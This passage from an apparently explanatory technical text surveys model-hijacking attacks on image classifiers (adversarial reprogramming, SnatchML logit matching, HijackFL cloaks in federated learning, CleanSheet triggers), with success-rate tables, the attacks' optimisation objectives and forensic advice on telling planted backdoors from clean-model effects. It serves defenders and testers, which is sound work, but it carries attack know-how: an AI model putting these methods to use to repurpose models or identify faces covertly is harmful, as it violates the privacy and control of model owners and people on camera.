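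Elsayed and colleagues also hid both the program and a shuffled digit in an ordinary photograph, with some loss of accuracy. Queries that look like photographs but get answers about digits therefore do not prove that the training set was poisoned.

Reprogramming complicates the comparison with a trusted model. A program computed for the suspect model may fail on the trusted one even if both are clean, because their parameters differ. The tester should therefore compute a new program for the trusted model and check whether it reaches similar accuracy. This problem is smaller for the Chameleon attacks, whose disguising network does not depend on the victim's parameters.

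### Reading a second task from the scores

*SnatchML* changes neither the model nor the input. The adversary collects at least one labelled reference image for each class of the second task, submits it and stores the model's logits. For a new image, the adversary finds the reference with the most similar logits and takes its label:

$$\hat y(x) = \ell_p, \qquad p = \arg\min_i\; \delta\big(z(x_i),\, z(x)\big).$$

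Here z gives the logits, δ measures distance, and $\ell_i$ is the label of the reference image $x_i$. An adversary with access to the inside of the model can compare its internal features instead. The paper reports these accuracies for tasks unrelated to the model's own:

| Model and its training data | Digits, from logits | Digits, from features | 40 faces, from logits | 40 faces, from features |
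|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 91% | 93% | 87% | 91% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 85% | 86% | 73% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 91% | 64% | 94% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 57% | 58% | 43% | 49% |

A hijacker can identify about 60% of the digits and 43–64% of the faces from the ten logits of a clean CIFAR-10 model, compared with 10% and 2.5% by guessing. A hijacker who saw only one top label per image could identify at most 25% of the faces if the 40 people were equally common.

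*SnatchML* explains this partly by comparing the network to a random projection, which can reduce the number of dimensions in data while roughly preserving the distances between points. Two similar-looking 3s therefore tend to get similar logits, even from a network never trained on digits. When the new task is related to the original one, the model may also have learned useful features by accident. One model trained only to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could be used to tell viral from bacterial cases with 78% accuracy.

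Given these results, reading digits from a CIFAR-10 model's logits with 60% accuracy is weak evidence of hijacking, because a clean model could give the same score. A score of 99% from the top label alone, on digits the accuser has not altered, is much stronger evidence. The tester should decode the trusted model's output the same way the accuser did, because a fixed label mapping and a comparison of logits can give very different scores for the same clean model.

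*SnatchML* also considers a case where the model's owner is the adversary. A company buys an emotion-recognition model from a reputable vendor and uses its outputs to identify people on camera. An inspection of the model and its training data would find nothing wrong.

Cleaning the training data does not defend against *SnatchML*, so the researchers tried changing the model. When they shrank one emotion-recognition network to a tenth of its width, its accuracy on emotions barely changed, going from 93.7% to 93.5%, but the attack's accuracy at identifying faces using the network's logits fell from 23.2% to 14.4%. They also trained models to recognise emotions while unlearning identities. One model's accuracy on emotions fell from 94% to 67%, while the attack's success rose slightly, from 29% to 33%.

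### Cloaks in federated learning

HijackFL, the attack by Li and colleagues, is the easiest to misclassify because the adversary takes part in training without tampering with it. The adversary is a client that trains honestly on the original task and sends the server ordinary updates. In return, it receives copies of the shared model and uses one to compute the cloaks.

For each original label y, the adversary first finds an "anchor", the internal features of an artificial image that the model assigns to y with at least 99% probability. The adversary then computes a cloak δ for each hijacking class h, such as the digit 3, by minimising

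$$\text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_h \oplus \delta),\, \Phi_y\big) + \lambda\,\text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_{\bar h} \oplus \delta),\, \Phi_{y^*}\big).$$

Φ gives the model's features, and ⊕ blends the digit and the cloak in equal parts. For example, the first term moves cloaked 3s towards the anchor for "cat". The second moves all other digits under the same cloak towards y*, the label reserved for mismatches.

The adversary computes the cloaks from a copy of the model and uses them later on the finished one. This works best if the copy is from a late round, when the model has almost stopped changing. With copies from round 150 of 200, the success rates were:

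| Original task | Hijacking task | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nine digits | 92.75% | 59.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine traffic signs | 75.45% | 50.60% |
| 100 classes of objects | Ten digits | 79.84% | 61.56% |
| 100 classes of objects | Ten traffic signs | 67.33% | 58.08% |

Attacks based on poisoning reached only 5–22% in the same setting.

Li and colleagues also tried one cloak for all the digits, which makes the attack resemble adversarial reprogramming. The success rate fell to 12.5%, close to chance. Elsayed and colleagues did far better with a single pattern, but they had access to the exact model they were attacking and used a much larger image around each digit.

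### Triggers without a backdoor

A working trigger does not prove tampering either. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Network by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) presents an attack called CleanSheet. The adversary looks for features in clean training data that models respond to especially strongly, and builds triggers from them. Adding such a trigger to any input misleads the model, much as in a backdoor attack, but the adversary has not touched the model's training.

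The average success rate was 97.5% on CIFAR-100 and 92.4% on German traffic signs. In all, Ge and colleagues tested 79 normally trained models, 68 pruned models (with parts of the network removed) and 39 models with defences.

The CleanSheet paper calls its method a "model hijacking attack", but the model does not perform a second task, as hijacking requires in Salem and colleagues' sense. The adversary gets a wrong answer when a trigger is present, which is a backdoor attacker's aim. Calling it a backdoor would also be misleading, since nobody planted anything. A tester who finds a trigger should therefore try to build an equally small and effective one for a trusted model before concluding that someone planted it.

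### Recording the aim and the point of attack

A single label such as "hijacking" does not separate what the adversary wants from where the adversary intervenes. The attacks in this section show why classifying an attack requires identifying both.

| Attack | What the adversary gets | Where the adversary intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | More errors | Training data |
| White-square backdoor | A chosen answer | Training data and later inputs |
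| CleanSheet | A wrong answer when a trigger is present | Inputs only |
| Chameleon attacks | A second task | Training data and later inputs |
| Adversarial reprogramming | A second task | Inputs only |
| HijackFL | A second task | Inputs only, using a copy of the model obtained during training |
| *SnatchML* | A second task | Neither, only the reading of the outputs |

The owner can infer what harm to expect from the attacker's aim, and what to repair from the point of attack. Retraining on clean data should remove a digit reader planted by poisoning, but it would not stop someone from computing a new program or new cloaks for the retrained model, or from comparing its logits.
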